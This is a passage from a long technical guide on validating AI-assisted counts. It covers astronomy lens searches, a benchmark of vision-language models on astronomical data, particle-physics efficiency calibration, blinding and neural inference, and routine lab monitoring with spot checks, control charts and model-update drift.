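The estimates also leave out lenses that people can't recognise. Volunteers and experts were both much less likely to spot painted lenses with faint arcs, and an arc that nobody notices in a random image isn't among the 31. The brightness cut at the start removed about another 25% of lenses. If the networks then found 60 to 66% of the rest, the catalogue contains a little under half of the lenses that people could have recognised in the full data release.

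The method will need networks that produce fewer false alarms as Euclid's survey grows. The finished survey should include about 300 million galaxies above the same brightness cut. If the networks passed on the same share of these, volunteers would receive about 22 million images. They looked at 115,329 in about six weeks, so at that pace they would need more than 20 years.

### General models with astronomical data

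Specialist networks need training for each type of object, so astronomers want to know whether a general model could do the sorting. Ren, Zuo and colleagues built AstroVLBench to test this (*A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks*, 2026). They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4, Qwen3-235B and Intern-S1-Pro, without extra training, on five types of data. Most of the questions involve active galaxies.

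The last column of the table gives the score that a program would get by always choosing the most common answer.

| Data and question | Cases | Best score | Model | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical images: active or ordinary galaxy | 557 | 74.5% | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| Sharp radio images: which of two types | 833 | 84.6% | Gemini 3 Pro | 52% |
| Blurrier radio images of the same galaxies | 833 | 55.3% | Gemini 3 Pro | 52% |
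| Brightness at many wavelengths: three classes | 168 | 57.7% | Gemini 3 Pro | 50% |
| Brightness over time: five classes | 142 | 61.3% | Gemini 3 Pro | 21% |
| Spectra: are two hydrogen lines present | 700 | 82.0% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% |
| Spectra: are the hydrogen lines broad | 500 | 87.4% | Gemini 3 Pro | 80% |
| Spectra: which of four classes | 400 | 55.8% | Gemini 3 Pro | about 25% |

Several models missed all or nearly all of a class. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B called all 557 optical images ordinary galaxies, missing all 300 active ones. On the question about broad lines, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Intern-S1-Pro each scored about 80% but recognised at most 3% of the 100 objects with broad lines. A survey using one of these models to count such objects would have reported almost none.

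#### Tables instead of plots

Ren and colleagues also gave three of the models the same measurements as a table of numbers instead of a plot. For brightness over time, this helped every model:

| Model | Plot | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.3% | 52.8% |

Observations of a changing object are sparse and irregular, so a plot can make regular pulsations look random. When the data were brightness at many wavelengths, the table helped only GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the plot, perhaps because the answer depends on the overall shape of the curve. A lab should therefore test both formats on its own data.

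The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper reports different scores for what appears to be the same test. On plots of brightness over time, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.1% in the main comparison but 30.3% elsewhere in the paper. On the two hydrogen lines, it scored 82.0% in the main comparison but 39.6% in another experiment.

Changing the prompt could also turn an undercount into an overcount. When the prompt explained the physics of each class, GPT-5.2 recognised none of the 30 RR Lyrae stars. When the prompt described what to look for, including how sparse observations distort these stars' pulsations, the model recognised 97% of them. But it also gave that label to 64% of the 22 Mira stars, which pulsate slowly, and to 40% of the 30 active galaxies. It therefore labelled at least 55 objects as RR Lyrae stars when there were 30.

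#### Right answers for wrong reasons

An astronomer examined the written reasoning behind 200 correct answers about spectra and judged it physically invalid in 26% of cases on average. The rate ranged from about 14% for Gemini 3 Pro to 34% for Grok-4, but the ranking is rough because there were only about 33 answers per model. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Intern-S1-Pro correctly answered that a spectrum did not show both hydrogen lines, but they mistook a carbon line from a very distant galaxy for one of them, when both hydrogen lines were outside the spectrum's range. If one more carbon line had been in view, the same mistake could easily have produced a wrong answer, so accuracy on a checked sample may not carry over to galaxies at other distances.

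The commercial models in this test date from 2025, and current ones may do better. In earlier studies, specialist methods scored 94 to 100% on classes of changing objects and 91% on radio images, but those studies used different data and trained their models for the task.

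## Counting events in particle physics: efficiencies, backgrounds and blinding

Particle physicists have a detailed simulator of their experiment, which most biologists and astronomers lack. It generates collisions from theory, follows each particle through a computer model of the detector and writes the result in the same format as real data. Physicists train their networks on these simulated collisions, where they know what every particle is. Real collisions differ from simulated ones in small ways that can bias a count, and much of the work behind a published result goes into measuring these differences.

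### From a count to a cross-section

Bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second inside ATLAS, one of the large detectors at the LHC. A fast selection called the trigger keeps about 3,000 of these crossings a second, and physicists call each recorded crossing an event. They select the events that look like the process they are studying and count them.

The count depends on how long the collider ran, so physicists convert it into a cross-section, which measures how readily collisions produce the process:

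cross-section = (observed events − background) ÷ (efficiency × luminosity)

- Observed events are those that pass the selection.
- Background is the expected number of events from other processes that also pass.
- Efficiency is the physicists' word for completeness, the share of real events of this process that pass.
- Luminosity is the amount of collision data, in inverse femtobarns. A process with a cross-section of 1 femtobarn occurs once per inverse femtobarn, on average.

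Apart from the luminosity, this formula is the same as the correction for a cell count with a fixed number of false marks. Rearranged, it gives the expected counts that agents had to predict in Collider-Bench.

Suppose 1,200 events pass the selection, 200 of them background, with an efficiency of 0.50 and 100 inverse femtobarns of data. The cross-section is 1,000 ÷ (0.50 × 100) = 20 femtobarns. The statistical error is √1,200, or about 35 events, which is 3.5% of the 1,000 signal events, so the result is 20.0 ± 0.7 femtobarns.

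The efficiency of 0.50 came from simulation. If a network selects the events and its efficiency on real collisions is 0.45, the true cross-section is 22.2 femtobarns, and the published value is wrong by about three times its statistical error. With a hundred times more data, the same bias would be about thirty times the statistical error.

In precise measurements, the statistical error is already a small part of the total. *Precise measurement of the tt̄ production cross-section and lepton differential distributions* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) reports a cross-section of 829.3 picobarns (a picobarn is 1,000 femtobarns) for producing pairs of top quarks. The uncertainty is ±1.3 picobarns from the size of the data sample, ±8.0 from experimental and theoretical effects, ±7.3 from luminosity and ±1.9 from beam energy.

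### Why simulation and data disagree

ATLAS uses a neural network called GN2 to recognise jets from b quarks, which appear in the decays of top quarks and Higgs bosons. A particle containing a b quark typically flies a few millimetres before it decays, so the tracks of its decay products don't point back to the collision. GN2 uses the tracks in a jet to estimate the probability that the jet came from a b quark, a charm quark, a tau particle or something lighter. It combines these four probabilities into one score, and physicists set a threshold that keeps, say, 70% of simulated b jets.

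The simulation only approximates how a quark turns into dozens of particles, and two standard programs for this step, Pythia and Herwig, give somewhat different jets. It also has to reproduce the state of the detector and the number of overlapping collisions, both of which change over the years. GN2 combines many track properties, so small errors in each can add up. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) calls correcting every badly simulated input impractical. ATLAS instead measures the finished network's efficiency on real jets, which works however complicated the network is.

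### Tag and probe

To measure an efficiency on real data, physicists need real particles whose identity they know without using the network. The Z boson supplies them, because it often decays into two muons or two electrons, and its mass is known to be about 91 GeV. The tag-and-probe method uses one of the pair to vouch for the other:

1. Find a muon that passes strict tests and that set off the trigger. This is the tag.
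2. Look for a second muon, the probe, with loose requirements that don't involve the network.
3. Keep pairs whose combined mass is close to 91 GeV. Their probes are almost all real muons.
4. Fit the distribution of masses to estimate how many pairs are there by chance, and subtract them.
5. Divide the number of probes that the network accepts by the number of all probes.

The tag must have set off the trigger, because otherwise the detector may have recorded the event only because of the probe. Easily detected probes would then be overrepresented, and the measured efficiency would be too high.

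Suppose the data contain 10,400 pairs, 400 of them by chance. The network accepts 4,510 probes, including 10 from chance pairs. The efficiency is 4,500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.45. Without subtracting the chance pairs, the estimate would be 4,510 ÷ 10,400 = 0.434, which is too low because the network rejects most of the false muons.

Physicists then run the same procedure on simulated Z bosons. If that gives 0.50, the scale factor is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90, and they multiply the simulated efficiency by it. In the example, the cross-section becomes 1,000 ÷ (0.50 × 0.90 × 100) = 22.2 femtobarns. With 10,000 probes, the scale factor is uncertain by about 1%, which raises the total error only from 3.5% to 3.6%. An uncertainty of 5% would raise it to 6%.

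#### Carrying a scale factor to other events

*Development and performance of a transformer-based lepton isolation algorithm* (2026) applies the method to an ATLAS network that separates muons and electrons made directly in W, Z or Higgs decays from those made inside jets. Its scale factors are close to 1, with the largest deviations at low momentum. The efficiency fell by a few per cent over the years as more collisions overlapped. The scale factors also differed by a few per cent from year to year, so ATLAS provides a separate set for each year.

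The network accepts a slightly larger fraction of muons and electrons in Z events than in top-quark events, where more jets surround them, so using the Z efficiency directly on top quarks would introduce an error. The scale factor is safer because the simulation also includes the effect of the extra jets, and only the simulation's error has to be the same in both kinds of event. ATLAS checked this assumption by comparing the network's scores in real and simulated top-quark events.

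This dependence on simulation is the main source of uncertainty. Swapping one simulation program for another changes the result by about 10% for the softest muons and electrons and by 2% above 40 GeV. The limited number of Z bosons contributes at most 0.3%.

One average scale factor can hide a local problem. In *Measurement of the W → μν cross-sections* (2025), from the LHCb experiment, most corrections were within about 1% of 1, but the trigger correction for muons closest to the beam was about 0.85. A selection with several steps also needs a scale factor for each step. *Measurements of the inclusive W and Z boson production cross sections* (2025), from CMS, splits a muon's efficiency into five stages and measures each one on probes that passed the previous stage.

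### Scale factors for GN2

Z bosons also decay into b quarks, but ordinary jets vastly outnumber the jets from these decays. The ATLAS Collaboration (2026) used top quarks instead in *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events*, because nearly every top quark decays into a W boson and a b quark. The team selected events from 2022 and 2023 with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and exactly two jets.

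Even in this sample's main region, both jets are b jets in only about 58% of events. Three other regions contain more events with one or no b jets. They are defined by the combined mass of each jet and its electron or muon, which is usually below about 150 GeV if both came from the same top quark. A single fit to all four regions estimates GN2's efficiency together with the mix of jets.

The resulting scale factors range from 0.9 to 1.3, depending on the jet's momentum and score. The table sorts simulated b jets by score and gives the uncertainty of the measured efficiency for jets with momentum between 60 and 140 GeV, the range with the most events.

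| b jets, by GN2 score | Statistical | Systematic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 65% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Next 5% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Next 7% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Next 8% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Next 5% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Lowest 10% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 7.8% |

For the lowest-scoring jets with momentum below 40 GeV, the uncertainty reaches 25%. The efficiency is therefore much less uncertain in an analysis that uses only high-scoring, energetic jets than in one that also accepts low-scoring, low-momentum ones.

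False positives need a scale factor too. In most score ranges, GN2 mislabels light jets as b jets 1.3 to 1.5 times as often in real data as in simulation. If all 200 background events in the worked example were simulated errors of this kind, the real number would be 260 to 300, and the measured cross-section would fall from 20 to between 18 and 18.8 femtobarns.

Errors also compound when an event needs several tagged jets. With a scale factor of 0.95 per jet, the combined factor is 0.90 for two jets and 0.81 for four. *Search for new physics in triple boson production in proton-proton collisions* (2026), from CMS, puts the uncertainty of its b-jet scale factors at 3 to 5% and assumes that the errors are all in the same direction, so the uncertainty for two tags is 6 to 10%.

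Physicists can also check the tagging efficiency using events with two b jets. They calculate it from how often the network tags both jets and how often it tags only one, with the same arithmetic as the two-reader estimate. Like that estimate, the check assumes independence, in this case that the chance of tagging one jet doesn't depend on whether the network tags the other.

Jets from a fast Higgs boson are harder to calibrate, because its two b quarks merge into one jet and no clean sample of such jets exists. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025) describes how CMS used three sets of substitute jets, selected in different ways and with little overlap. The three sets of scale factors agreed within their uncertainties. This is reassuring, but all the substitute jets could differ from real Higgs jets in the same way.

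Most scale factors apply at fixed thresholds, but some analyses use the whole score. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) shifts the simulated scores until their distribution matches real data. Either kind of correction applies to only one version of a network. GN3 rejects about 2.3 times as many light jets as its predecessor, GN2, in simulated top-quark events, according to the conference paper *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026). GN3 needs its own calibration before anyone can rely on that gain in real data.

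### Finding the right collision point

A tagger like GN2 depends on localization. Events recorded by ATLAS in 2015–18 contained, on average, 33 collisions besides the one of interest, spread along the beam. Software joins detector hits into tracks, traces the tracks back to points called vertices and picks the vertex whose tracks have the largest sum of squared momenta. If it picks the wrong vertex or merges two neighbouring ones, tracks can seem to start away from the collision, and an ordinary jet can look like a b jet.

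A misplaced jet can also change the count directly. The GN2 calibration accepts only events with exactly two jets, so an extra jet from an overlapping collision makes a good event fail the selection. ATLAS uses another algorithm to remove such jets. GN2 also trains on two localization tasks, predicting where each track came from and which tracks share a vertex. But *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* and the calibration paper both evaluate the final jet score, so a good scale factor doesn't show that the vertices are right.

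*Track and Vertex Reconstruction with the ATLAS Inner Detector* (2026) measures how often the software finds a muon's track. It uses muons recorded by the outer muon detectors, which show that a muon was there even if the inner detector's software missed it. The efficiency is above 99.7% nearly everywhere. But the selection requires muons with little activity around them, which are the easiest tracks to find. The muon efficiency is therefore a poor guide to how many tracks the software finds in the core of a dense jet, where several particles can cross the same pixel.

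### Estimating the background from real data

Simulation is often least reliable about rare mistakes. In the GN2 calibration, ATLAS checked the rate of false electrons by selecting events where the electron and muon had the same charge, which top-quark pairs seldom produce. The real data contained up to 5.5 times as many false electrons as the simulation predicted. Events with false electrons make up only about one in a thousand of the main sample, but not knowing their exact rate adds an uncertainty of 1 to 7% to GN2's efficiency for jets with momentum below 40 GeV. The effect is small for more energetic jets.

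A sample like this, with little signal and a selection close to the main one, is called a control region. When the signal is a particle of known mass, physicists can use the data on either side of that mass, called sidebands. Suppose the signal lies between 120 and 130 GeV, and 800 events lie between 100 and 120 GeV or between 130 and 150 GeV. That is 20 events per GeV, so the signal window should hold 200 background events. The counting error on this estimate is √800 ÷ 4, or about 7 events. The method assumes that the background varies smoothly with mass, and physicists usually fit several curves to see how much the estimate depends on the choice of curve.

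#### A bump made by the network

A network can break the assumption that background varies smoothly with mass. If physicists train it on signal events that all have a mass of 125 GeV, the easiest thing for it to learn is that events near 125 GeV are signal. It then accepts background near that mass more often than elsewhere.

Suppose there is no signal and every 10 GeV range holds 10,000 background events. The network accepts 2% of them in the sidebands and 3% near 125 GeV. The sidebands predict 200 events in the signal window, but it contains 300. The excess of 100 is more than six times its uncertainty, and the cross-section formula gives 2 femtobarns for a particle that doesn't exist. Testing on more data would make the false excess more statistically significant.

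Removing the mass from the inputs may not help, because a network can still calculate it from the particles' energies and directions. Physicists instead train on signals with a range of masses or add a penalty for any relation between score and mass. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) cites more than a dozen papers on making networks insensitive to an unwanted quantity, several of them about mass. Reducing the dependence on mass usually makes a network somewhat worse at separating signal from background. Analysts can check any network by plotting how the share of background that passes varies with mass, in simulation and in a control region, and looking for a peak.

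A cell counter can sculpt a result in the same way. If a lab trains a network on images where treated cells are always sparse, the network may classify cells as treated because they are sparse.

### Hiding the answer

An analysis involves dozens of reasonable choices, such as where to set thresholds, which curve to fit to the background and which data to discard. People who can see the result tend to stop looking for mistakes when it matches their expectations, and may unintentionally settle on the version that gives the most interesting answer. If someone tried 20 independent selections on data without a signal, the chance that at least one would show an excess of at least two standard deviations is 37%. In practice, variations on one selection overlap, so the chance is smaller, but it is still well above the 2% for a single attempt.

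Blinding keeps physicists from adjusting their analysis to get the result they expect. They fix the selection, the background estimate and the list of uncertainties before looking at the signal region, using sidebands and control regions to estimate the background. When the result is a single number, they can add a secret offset to it and remove the offset at the end. They can also open a small random part of the data first, as Just Furnish Context does with its 10% sample.

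Analysts also have to freeze the network before they look at the signal region, because the result could influence any later retraining. Anyone who finds a genuine mistake after unblinding should correct it and report the results from before and after the correction. Blinding doesn't remove a bias that was already in the analysis, such as an efficiency taken to be 0.50 when it is really 0.45.

### Closure tests and neural inference at ATLAS

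A closure test runs the complete analysis on simulated data and checks that it recovers the known answer. ATLAS tested the fit in the GN2 calibration this way, including on samples with a different mix of jets, and found negligible bias. Signal injection is a closure test in which physicists add a simulated signal of known size, much as astronomers add artificial stars to images. As with coverage tests, a test on data from the simulator used in the analysis can't detect that simulator's errors, so using a second simulator makes the test stricter.

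These tests matter most when a network does more than select events. *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (2024), from ATLAS, looks for Higgs bosons that exist only briefly, with a mass far above the usual 125 GeV, and decay to four electrons or muons. Quantum theory lets this process interfere with its background, so the expected count doesn't simply rise with the signal:

expected events = B + √μ × I + μ × S

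Here μ is the signal strength relative to theory, B the background, S the signal and I the interference, which can be negative. If B = 100, I = −20 and S = 10, the formula gives 100 events for μ = 0, 90 for μ = 1 and 100 again for μ = 4, so a count of 100 could mean either no signal or four times the predicted signal.

ATLAS therefore used 14 measured properties of each event and a form of simulation-based inference. A network learns to separate events simulated under two hypotheses and gives each event a score s. The ratio of the event's probabilities under the two hypotheses is then s ÷ (1 − s), so a score of 0.8 means the event is four times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The analysis multiplies the ratios of all events.

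The ATLAS Collaboration (2024) explains in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* why this method requires more checking than ordinary event selection. A poor selection network makes an analysis less sensitive, but physicists can still calculate the probability of each event count correctly. In simulation-based inference, an error in the network's score directly changes the result. If the likelihood ratio for each of 100 events were 1% too high, the product would be 2.7 times too high.

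The two ATLAS papers describe these checks:

- Analysts used the ratios to reweight one simulated sample so that it should look like another, then compared the two, including in quantities that the networks had not been trained on.
- They trained a second network to tell the reweighted sample from the genuine one, and it couldn't.
- They compared the scores with the actual share of events from each hypothesis, as in a reliability diagram.
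- They averaged 100 to 700 networks for each ratio and used the spread to estimate the uncertainty from limited training data.
- They ran the analysis on simulated data with many known signal strengths and recovered each one. It also worked when they replaced the main background with events from a different simulation program.
- They set the size of the main background from a control region in real data. The simulation turned out to predict about 11% too few events without jets and about 17% too many with two or more.
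- They built the intervals from thousands of simulated repetitions of the experiment, because the standard formula doesn't hold for this problem.

The analysis also has 127 adjustable parameters for known sources of uncertainty, and the fit didn't move any of them significantly from its expected value. The table compares the result with an earlier ATLAS analysis of the same data, which used histograms. The evidence is for the existence of these Higgs bosons.

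| | Histograms | Neural inference |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength | 0.79 (+1.21, −0.77) | 0.87 (+0.75, −0.54) |
| Expected evidence | 0.5 standard deviations | 1.3 |
| Observed evidence | 0.8 standard deviations | 2.5 |

The expected figures are a fairer measure of the method, because the real data were favourable by chance. If theory is right, evidence this strong would occur about 11% of the time. The statistical error is about four times the systematic error, so a modest bias in the networks would be hard to notice in this result but would matter more with more data. The test with a different program replaced only one background, and both versions of that background use the same order of theoretical approximation.

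### A competition for honest error bars

*FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge that tested whether networks can give reliable intervals when the data are distorted. Entrants received 280 million simulated collisions and had to estimate the amount of Higgs signal in new data sets, with a 68.27% interval for each. The main background is about a thousand times more common than the signal. The organisers altered each test set by unknown amounts in six ways, three affecting the measured energies and three affecting the size of the backgrounds.

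The score rewarded narrow intervals but penalised wrong coverage. With 100 test sets, there was no penalty for coverage between about 59% and 78%. Intervals with 50% coverage were scored as if they were about 15 times as wide, and those with 87% coverage as if they were about 9 times as wide. The penalty was heavier for low coverage because physicists consider overconfidence worse than caution.

Two entries tied for first place. A team from Vienna's Institute of High Energy Physics modelled how each distortion changes the data and estimated the distortions together with the signal. Its intervals were about 20% narrower than those from a conventional histogram analysis. Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois trained networks whose outputs change little under the distortions. Their results were only weakly correlated, so combining the methods might work better than using either alone.

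On the public leaderboard, the two scored 0.878 and 0.823. In the final test, which used 1,000 true signal values instead of 10, they scored −0.582 and −0.576, and the third-placed entry fell from 0.179 to −2.16. Some of the fall may come from a stricter test. If all 100,000 final data sets were counted together, the penalty-free coverage range would shrink to 68.0–68.6%, and even a small coverage error would be penalized heavily. Entrants also cut their intervals off at 3 because they knew that no true value was higher, which they couldn't know in a real measurement.

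Benato and colleagues acknowledge that the challenge covers only "known unknowns". Entrants had a program that reproduced all six distortions exactly. A seventh distortion that nobody had thought of could have ruined the coverage without the intervals showing it.

*FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), a follow-up using maps of matter in the universe, also tested entries on cosmological models that entrants had not seen. The leading entries' coverage was generally close to the stated level. The entry that won on familiar models did not win on unseen ones, but there were too few unseen models to rank most entries reliably.

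### Without a trusted simulator

Neural inference is the hardest of these practices to transfer, because its probability ratios are only as accurate as the simulator. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics*, point out that a large simulated training set adds no new observations. In their example, only a modest number of neutron stars provide useful data, so the conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions built into the simulations. A closure test is still worth running, but passing it shows only that the software is consistent with those assumptions.

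Tag and probe needs no simulator, but it does need a second way to recognise the object that doesn't use the model's input. A biologist could add a red fluorescent marker to some cells, identify them in the red channel and check how many of them the network finds in an ordinary microscope image. The marked cells must be as easy to find as the unmarked ones, or the measured efficiency won't apply to both. For example, healthy cells may take up the marker better and also be easier to find, which would make the measured efficiency too high. The biologist can test for this by comparing the size and brightness of marked and unmarked cells.

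A lab without a simulator can still use scale factors if it replaces the simulation with its original checked sample. Suppose the network found 85% of the cells in that sample, and marked cells show that its efficiency has dropped by a tenth with a new batch of stain. The lab would then use 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%, assuming that the stain affects marked and unmarked cells alike.

Sidebands work for any measurement where the signal occupies a known, narrow range and the background is smooth, such as a peak in a chemical spectrum. Debris on a slide has no sideband. The nearest equivalent is a blank slide or an unstained control, which may not contain the same debris.

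Blinding works for AI counts just as it does in particle physics, and it takes almost no effort. Someone outside the analysis replaces the labels "treated" and "control" with codes, and the lab chooses its thresholds, exclusions and model version before getting the key. The codes don't help if the treatment is obvious in the images, as it is when a drug kills most of the cells. In that case the lab can choose its settings on a separate set of images and leave the rest unopened until those settings are final.

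## Accepting and reporting counts in routine use

A lab that hides its labels until its settings are final should also decide in advance how much error it will accept, because people who have already seen the error tend to find reasons to call it small. Once the counter passes, the lab still has to notice if a later change of stain, microscope or model stops the counter from working.

### Limits written down before the test

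Chemists call such a limit a target uncertainty. The dictionary of IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines *target measurement uncertainty* as an upper limit chosen for the intended use of the result. Eurachem/CITAC's *Setting the Target Measurement Uncertainty* (2015) uses the example of an alloy's gold content, where a small error can be worth a lot of money.

For a count, the limit depends on the smallest effect that matters. The table gives an invented example for each use.

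| Use | What matters | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search aid | Missing more than one rare object in ten would spoil the conclusion | Completeness of at least 90%, purity of at least 5% (20 images to inspect per find) |
| Relative comparison | The study must detect a 20% reduction | Model count ÷ true count differs by at most 5% between conditions |
| Absolute value | A batch must hold at least 100 million cells, and most hold about 120 million | Total uncertainty of at most ±15% |

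A result passes only if its whole error bar is inside the limit. If the search aid finds 57 of 60 known objects, its measured completeness is 95%, but with so few objects the true figure could be as low as 88%, so the lab can't yet claim 90%. To claim 90% with three misses, it would need 76 known objects.

A 5% bias in the comparison can make a true 20% reduction look like anything from 16% to 24%, which is tolerable. But it can make a 5% drop appear where there is no effect, and with thousands of images that drop would be statistically significant. The lab should also write down that it won't interpret differences below 5%, whatever the p-value.

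For the cell batches, a reading of 120 million with an uncertainty of ±15% means at least 102 million cells. A reading of 110 million could mean as few as 93.5 million. If most batches read about 110 million, the lab needs a counter with an uncertainty of ±9% or less.

A lab shouldn't derive its acceptance limit from the results it will judge, because a method will usually pass a limit based on its own scatter. *Acceptability Limits for Inter-instrument Variability in Viral Serological Tests* points out that a Bland–Altman plot shows how far two methods differ but not whether the difference is acceptable, which people have to decide in advance. The researchers had no preset standard for their two instruments, so they calculated a 5% limit from their own data. They want others to validate this limit before anyone adopts it.

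PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft rule on AI in medicine manufacturing, sets the same order of work, requiring an expert to approve the acceptance criteria before testing starts. The model must also do at least as well as the process it replaces, so a factory must first measure how accurate its human counters are. For counting, that comparison has to cover bias as well as average error.

### Checking a random few

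Nobody can inspect every output in routine use, so people check a random sample. Suppose a lab checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The lab can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

The rule of three is a quick way to estimate the upper limit on the error rate after n checks without an error. The limit is 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence and 4.6 ÷ n at 99%. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works for any confidence level.

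Ruling out rarer errors, or tolerating a few errors in the sample, takes more checks:

| Errors found | Checks to show a rate below 1% | Checks to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The lab should choose its row before it starts checking. If it plans 300 checks, finds one error and then carries on to 475, its real confidence is a little below 95%.

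The size of the errors determines which error rate the lab has to rule out. If images average 50 cells and the counter is 400 too high on 1% of them, the average is 4 cells, or 8%, too high. To keep that bias below half a cell, the lab would need to establish that the error rate is below 0.125%, which takes 2,400 checks without such an error. Having software flag every count above 300 for inspection would take much less work.

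These figures assume that the checks are independent and that the person checking notices every error. Checks of images from the same slide are not independent. If the person catches only 80% of errors, 300 clean checks let the lab rule out error rates above 1.25%, rather than above 1%. The lab also has to define an error first, for example as a count that differs from a person's by more than 20%.

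Outputs that nobody would otherwise look at need to be sampled and checked separately. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has passed as normal, since relying on reports of harm would probably miss problems. For a cell counter, the equivalent is to check a random selection of the images in which it found no cells.

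Spot checks are slow to reveal a change in the error rate. A lab that checks ten outputs a week takes 30 weeks to reach 300, so the 1% limit applies to the average rate over that period. If the error rate jumped to 10% in week 29, there would still be a 12% chance of finding no errors in the last 20 checks.

### Watching the counter and the images

Accuracy can change because the counter has changed or because the images have. To detect a change in the counter, a lab can regularly rerun it on a fixed set of images with known counts. The set should include crowded fields and blanks, and the lab should not tune the counter on it. A specialist network running on the lab's own computer should usually return the same numbers on each run, so any difference needs an explanation.

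A general model's answers vary from run to run, so the lab needs a control chart, which plots each result against limits set from earlier results. Suppose the known images contain 10,000 cells, and over 20 initial runs the model's total averages 9,500 with a standard deviation of 60. Limits three standard deviations from that average are 9,320 and 9,680. An unchanged counter would fall outside them about once in 370 runs.

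These limits catch large changes but usually miss small ones. If the model starts finding 1% fewer cells, each run has only about an 8% chance of falling below 9,320. Charts therefore usually have extra rules, such as an alarm after nine runs in a row on the same side of the average. The chance that any given nine runs will set off this alarm is about 0.4% if the counter hasn't changed and about 59% after the 1% drop. A cumulative sum, which keeps a running total of the deviations, also picks up small steady changes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes one for chest X-ray software, with separate alarms for too many and too few findings.

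Control charts detected a real change after a software upgrade at a hospital in Eindhoven, where a network outlines organs on scans before radiotherapy and staff correct the outlines. Van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, charted the size of these corrections for 3,093 outlines over six months. The charts flagged 93 outliers, 12 of which were human errors. The chart for the humerus (the upper arm bone) showed no shifts before the planning software was upgraded and four afterward, when the outlines needed larger corrections. Staff had noticed the same problem.

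This kind of chart works only if staff keep making corrections. If they start to trust the network too much and stop, the chart will show an improvement. Staff corrected somewhat less in routine use than in the initial tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. Van Acht and colleagues think people probably took extra care during the tests.

To detect a change in the images, the lab compares new ones with those in the checked sample. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) lists two standard tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for example of image brightness. The population stability index (PSI) compares shares in categories:

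PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the counter misses 2 cells in a sparse image, 10 in a medium one and 40 in a crowded one.

| Type of image | Share in the checked sample | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Crowded | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |

The PSI is 0.22. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.1 deserve attention and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift. The effect on the count is more informative. The counter has not changed, but its average undercount rises from 7.4 to 13.5 cells per image, so the old correction now leaves the average count about 6 cells too low.

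With many images, the tests also flag differences too small to matter. For two groups of 10,000 images, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 0.02 is statistically significant. A treatment that works can also change the distribution of counts, so it is safer to test image properties such as focus and brightness, or to use only untreated controls.

The lab also needs a written rule for what to do after an alarm. A sensible rule is to stop using new counts, treat every count since the last good check as suspect, and find the cause. If the counter or the images have really changed, the lab draws a new checked sample, recalculates the correction and recounts the suspect images. The longer the lab waits between reruns of its known images, the more work it may have to redo, from a week's worth with weekly checks to six months' worth with checks twice a year.

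### A model update is a new instrument

A correction applies to only one version of a model. Suppose the old version found 85% of the cells and made no false marks, so the lab divides its counts by 0.85. If a better version finds 95%, again with no false marks, dividing by 0.85 gives a total about 12% too high until the lab recalibrates.

A lab using a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, may not know that anything has changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that the provider can alter the model's weights, the way it splits text into tokens, the hidden instructions or the software that runs it. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly gave OpenAI models the same numerical test over 18 months, asking them to predict a material's band gap, an electrical property, from its chemical formula.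 The typical error strayed from its own average by up to 9% for GPT-4, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. Some of this may be random variation, but the researchers trace GPT-4o's jump to a change at the provider on one day in November 2024.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that bugs in its serving systems made some Claude models worse in August and September 2025, although the model names stayed the same. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had much more trouble than others. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the problem.

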